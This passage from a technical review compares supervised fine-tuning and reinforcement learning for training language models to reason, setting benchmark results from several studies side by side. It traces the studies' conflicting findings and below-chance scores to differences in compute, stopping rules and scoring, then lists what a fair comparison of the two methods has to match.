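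They also ran GRPO from the same base model, on the same problems and for the same number of weight updates. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning benchmarks, and the results for general abilities were mixed. They don't conclude that SFT is better, because the two runs used different amounts of compute and GRPO is sensitive to how the experimenter designs the reward.

### One base model, one teacher and opposite results

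Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the same base model on mathematics answers from Huan's project. This gives three studies in which Qwen3-14B-Base learned mathematics by SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B. Each table cell shows the score before and after training.

| Study | Passes | GPQA-Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | IFEval (%) | HaluEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
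| Huan and colleagues | 1.5 | 42.6 → 55.9 | 29.7 → 21.9 | 69.2 → 42.3 | 35.7 → 2.3 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 1.5 | 42.4 → 56.1 | 29.4 → 18.8 | 66.2 → 22.0 | 35.8 → 0.0 |
| Ren and colleagues | 8 | 44.1 → 63.3 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 64.2 → 68.9 | 54.7 → 72.8 |

All three studies found a clear gain in science. In coding and instruction following, two found a serious loss and one found a gain. Stopping training early may explain part of this disagreement. Cheng et al. tested their SFT model after 117 weight updates and Ren et al. tested theirs after 640, so Cheng's model may still have been in the early dip in performance.

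The HaluEval scores are hard to explain in the same way. In this test, a model has to tell factual text from invented text, so guessing would be right about half the time. A score of 0.0% suggests that the scoring program found no usable answers. When Ren and colleagues trained for a single pass in small batches, the HaluEval score reached 75.2%, although that run also made 640 updates.

On IFEval, Ren and colleagues removed the model's thinking before they scored the reply. The scoring details in the other two studies don't mention this step. If a prompt asks for fewer than 100 words and the scoring program also counts the thinking, a model that thinks at length will fail even if its final reply is within the limit. Re-scoring the stored responses with the thinking removed would show whether this affected the results.

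The base model's scores need the same care. Cheng and colleagues measured Qwen3-14B-Base at 54.3% on ACPBench, while Huan and colleagues measured it at 10.7%. The RL models scored almost the same in the two studies, 66.1% and 65.4%, so RL appears to add about 12 points in the first and 55 in the second.

### Giving both methods the same number of attempts

RL learns from several attempts at each problem, while an SFT dataset often has one answer per problem. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues tested how much this difference matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem under RL. On 12 benchmarks outside mathematics, the base model averaged 33.8 and the RL model 43.8.

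SFT first used one correct answer for each problem that had one, about 15,000 in all. Later SFT datasets had about 138,000 samples each, to match the total number of RL attempts. Because most RL attempts fail, 71% of these samples end in a wrong answer. The answers came from the stronger Qwen3-14B, the RL-trained model, or both.

| Source of the SFT answers | About 15,000 samples | About 138,000 samples |
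|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

With the larger datasets, SFT matched RL. With mixed sources, it scored 0.6 points higher, but that lead is about as large as its standard error, which doesn't include variation between training runs. In a repeat with Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5, so together these results support a tie.

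The source of the answers mattered at least as much as their number. With 138,000 samples from Qwen3-14B alone, SFT was still 7 points behind RL. It caught up only when most of the answers came from a model already trained with RL. The result shows that SFT can pass on what RL produced, but a developer who wants to avoid RL altogether can't use this method.

More samples also mean more training, so Hou and colleagues repeated smaller sets of samples until the training compute was about equal. The full set still did best. Ren and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Their model scored 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond after eight passes through 2,500 examples, but 46.8% after one pass through 20,000. The difference in training budgets may explain the conflicting results. Ren's model processed only about 20,000 examples in total, counting repeats, and repetition may help a model learn from long,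 unfamiliar answers at that stage. Hou's model processed well over 100,000, and at that point new examples may help more than repeats.

Hou and colleagues think larger datasets help because they include rare solution methods. They had a language model label the methods in each answer and found 138, including modular arithmetic and the pigeonhole principle. When they left out samples with the rarest methods, the trained model used those methods less often on MMLU-Pro and got fewer answers right with them (40 compared with 108).

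### Scores below chance on MMLU-Pro

MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so random guessing should get about 10% right. In Hou's results with one answer per problem, the base model scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7%, and the model trained on Qwen3-14B's answers 1.1%. The test has about 12,000 questions, so chance can't explain a score as low as 1.1%. Lack of knowledge can't explain it either, because the model could still get about 10% by guessing.

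One possible explanation is that the SFT model may state its choice in a form the evaluation software doesn't recognise, or run out of space before it reaches an answer. The appendix names the software and the chat template, but it doesn't give the rule for extracting answers or the share of responses in which the software found one, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. SFT on long answers doesn't always lower the score. Ren and colleagues used the same software for MMLU-Pro with different settings, and their 14B model rose from 61.8% to 74.4% after this kind of training.

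A related test, MMLU-Pro+, shows the same collapse, from 21.0% for the base model to 0.8%. Leaving out both tests changes the comparison considerably.

| Model, with one answer per problem for SFT | Average of 12 tests | Average without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's answers | 38.7 | 43.2 |
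| SFT on 70% RL-trained model, 30% Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |

RL's lead over SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.0, and the 70/30 mixture nearly matches RL with a ninth of the samples. If format is the cause, part of the gain from the larger datasets may have come from readable answers on these two tests. If it isn't, the SFT models have a serious fault that the average hides. An evaluator should read some MMLU-Pro responses before using the average to compare the methods.

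### Where RL loses, and what it can still reach

The study by Cheng and colleagues also weakens the slogan's claim about RL. After RL on mathematics, Qwen3-14B-Base improved in coding, science and planning, but its score for using software tools fell from 30.9% to 22.7% and its IFEval score from 66.2% to 59.6%. Gemma-3-12B, trained by RL on the same problems, improved at tool use, from 43.3% to 52.6%, but got slightly worse at science and planning. Because the effects differed between the two models, testing only one would have been misleading.

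SFT still did worse overall. The Gemma SFT model fell below its starting score on every test outside mathematics. It scored 0.0% on two of them, so how the tests were scored may again explain part of the drop. One of these, a science test, allowed only 4,096 tokens per response, although the SFT training answers could be four times as long.

They also measured coverage, or Pass@N, which is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. Its Pass@1 is 1% and its Pass@1024 is almost 100%. If RL raises one problem to 50% and lowers the other to zero, Pass@1 rises to 25% while Pass@1024 falls to 50%. Whether RL has improved the model therefore depends on how many attempts the user can make.

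| Model and test | Pass@1, base → RL (%) | Pass@1024, base → RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

Each AIME set has 30 problems, so the changes there amount to two problems and could be due to chance. The changes are larger on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the base models rarely solve. Pass@1024 means little on GPQA-Diamond, because a model that guesses among four options 1,024 times will almost certainly pick the right one at least once.

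Cheng and colleagues explain these shifts by separating the choice of strategy from its execution. In their mathematical model, RL favours every strategy that works on the training problems and keeps the base model's preferences among them, while SFT favours only the strategies in the demonstrations. Performance on a new task improves if the task needs a favoured strategy and falls if it needs a different one. Across 240 questions, with 16 answers to each, the RL model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. In 12.7% of its responses, the RL model used a strategy that the base model hadn't used on that question, but 16 samples are too few to show that the base model could never have used it.

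### What a fair comparison has to match

The SFT and RL runs should use the same problems, the same number of answers per problem and, as far as possible, answers from the same source. An RL model learns from its own attempts, so comparing it with a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers changes both the training method and the source of the answers. Another SFT run, on the base model's own correct attempts, would help to separate the two effects.

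Equal numbers of weight updates don't mean equal compute, because RL also has to generate its attempts. In Huan's experiment, RL generated about 1.1 million responses (140 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem), while the SFT model learned from at most 47,000 different ones. Preparing SFT data can take extra compute too. Hou and colleagues sampled up to 128 responses to find one correct answer, and their best datasets required a finished RL run. A report should count this compute or at least mention it.

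Both methods need the same rule for when to stop. The experimenter could take each run's best checkpoint on a separate validation set that includes tasks outside mathematics, or publish the full curves. *The Generalization Spectrum* instead matched checkpoints by recall of the training problems. Stopping after a fixed number of passes through the training data is a poor rule, because it may compare one method during a temporary drop in performance with the other near its peak.

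The SFT and RL runs should start from the same checkpoint, and the experimenter should repeat the comparison with a second model family and a second model size. Otherwise, readers can easily mistake a result specific to Qwen3-14B-Base for a general result about SFT.

The scoring should treat both models' responses alike, and the re-scoring check for format gain applies here too. Each model needs enough room to finish its response, and the scoring program should ignore the thinking. If a multiple-choice score is well below chance, the experimenter should inspect the responses and re-score them before including that test in the average.
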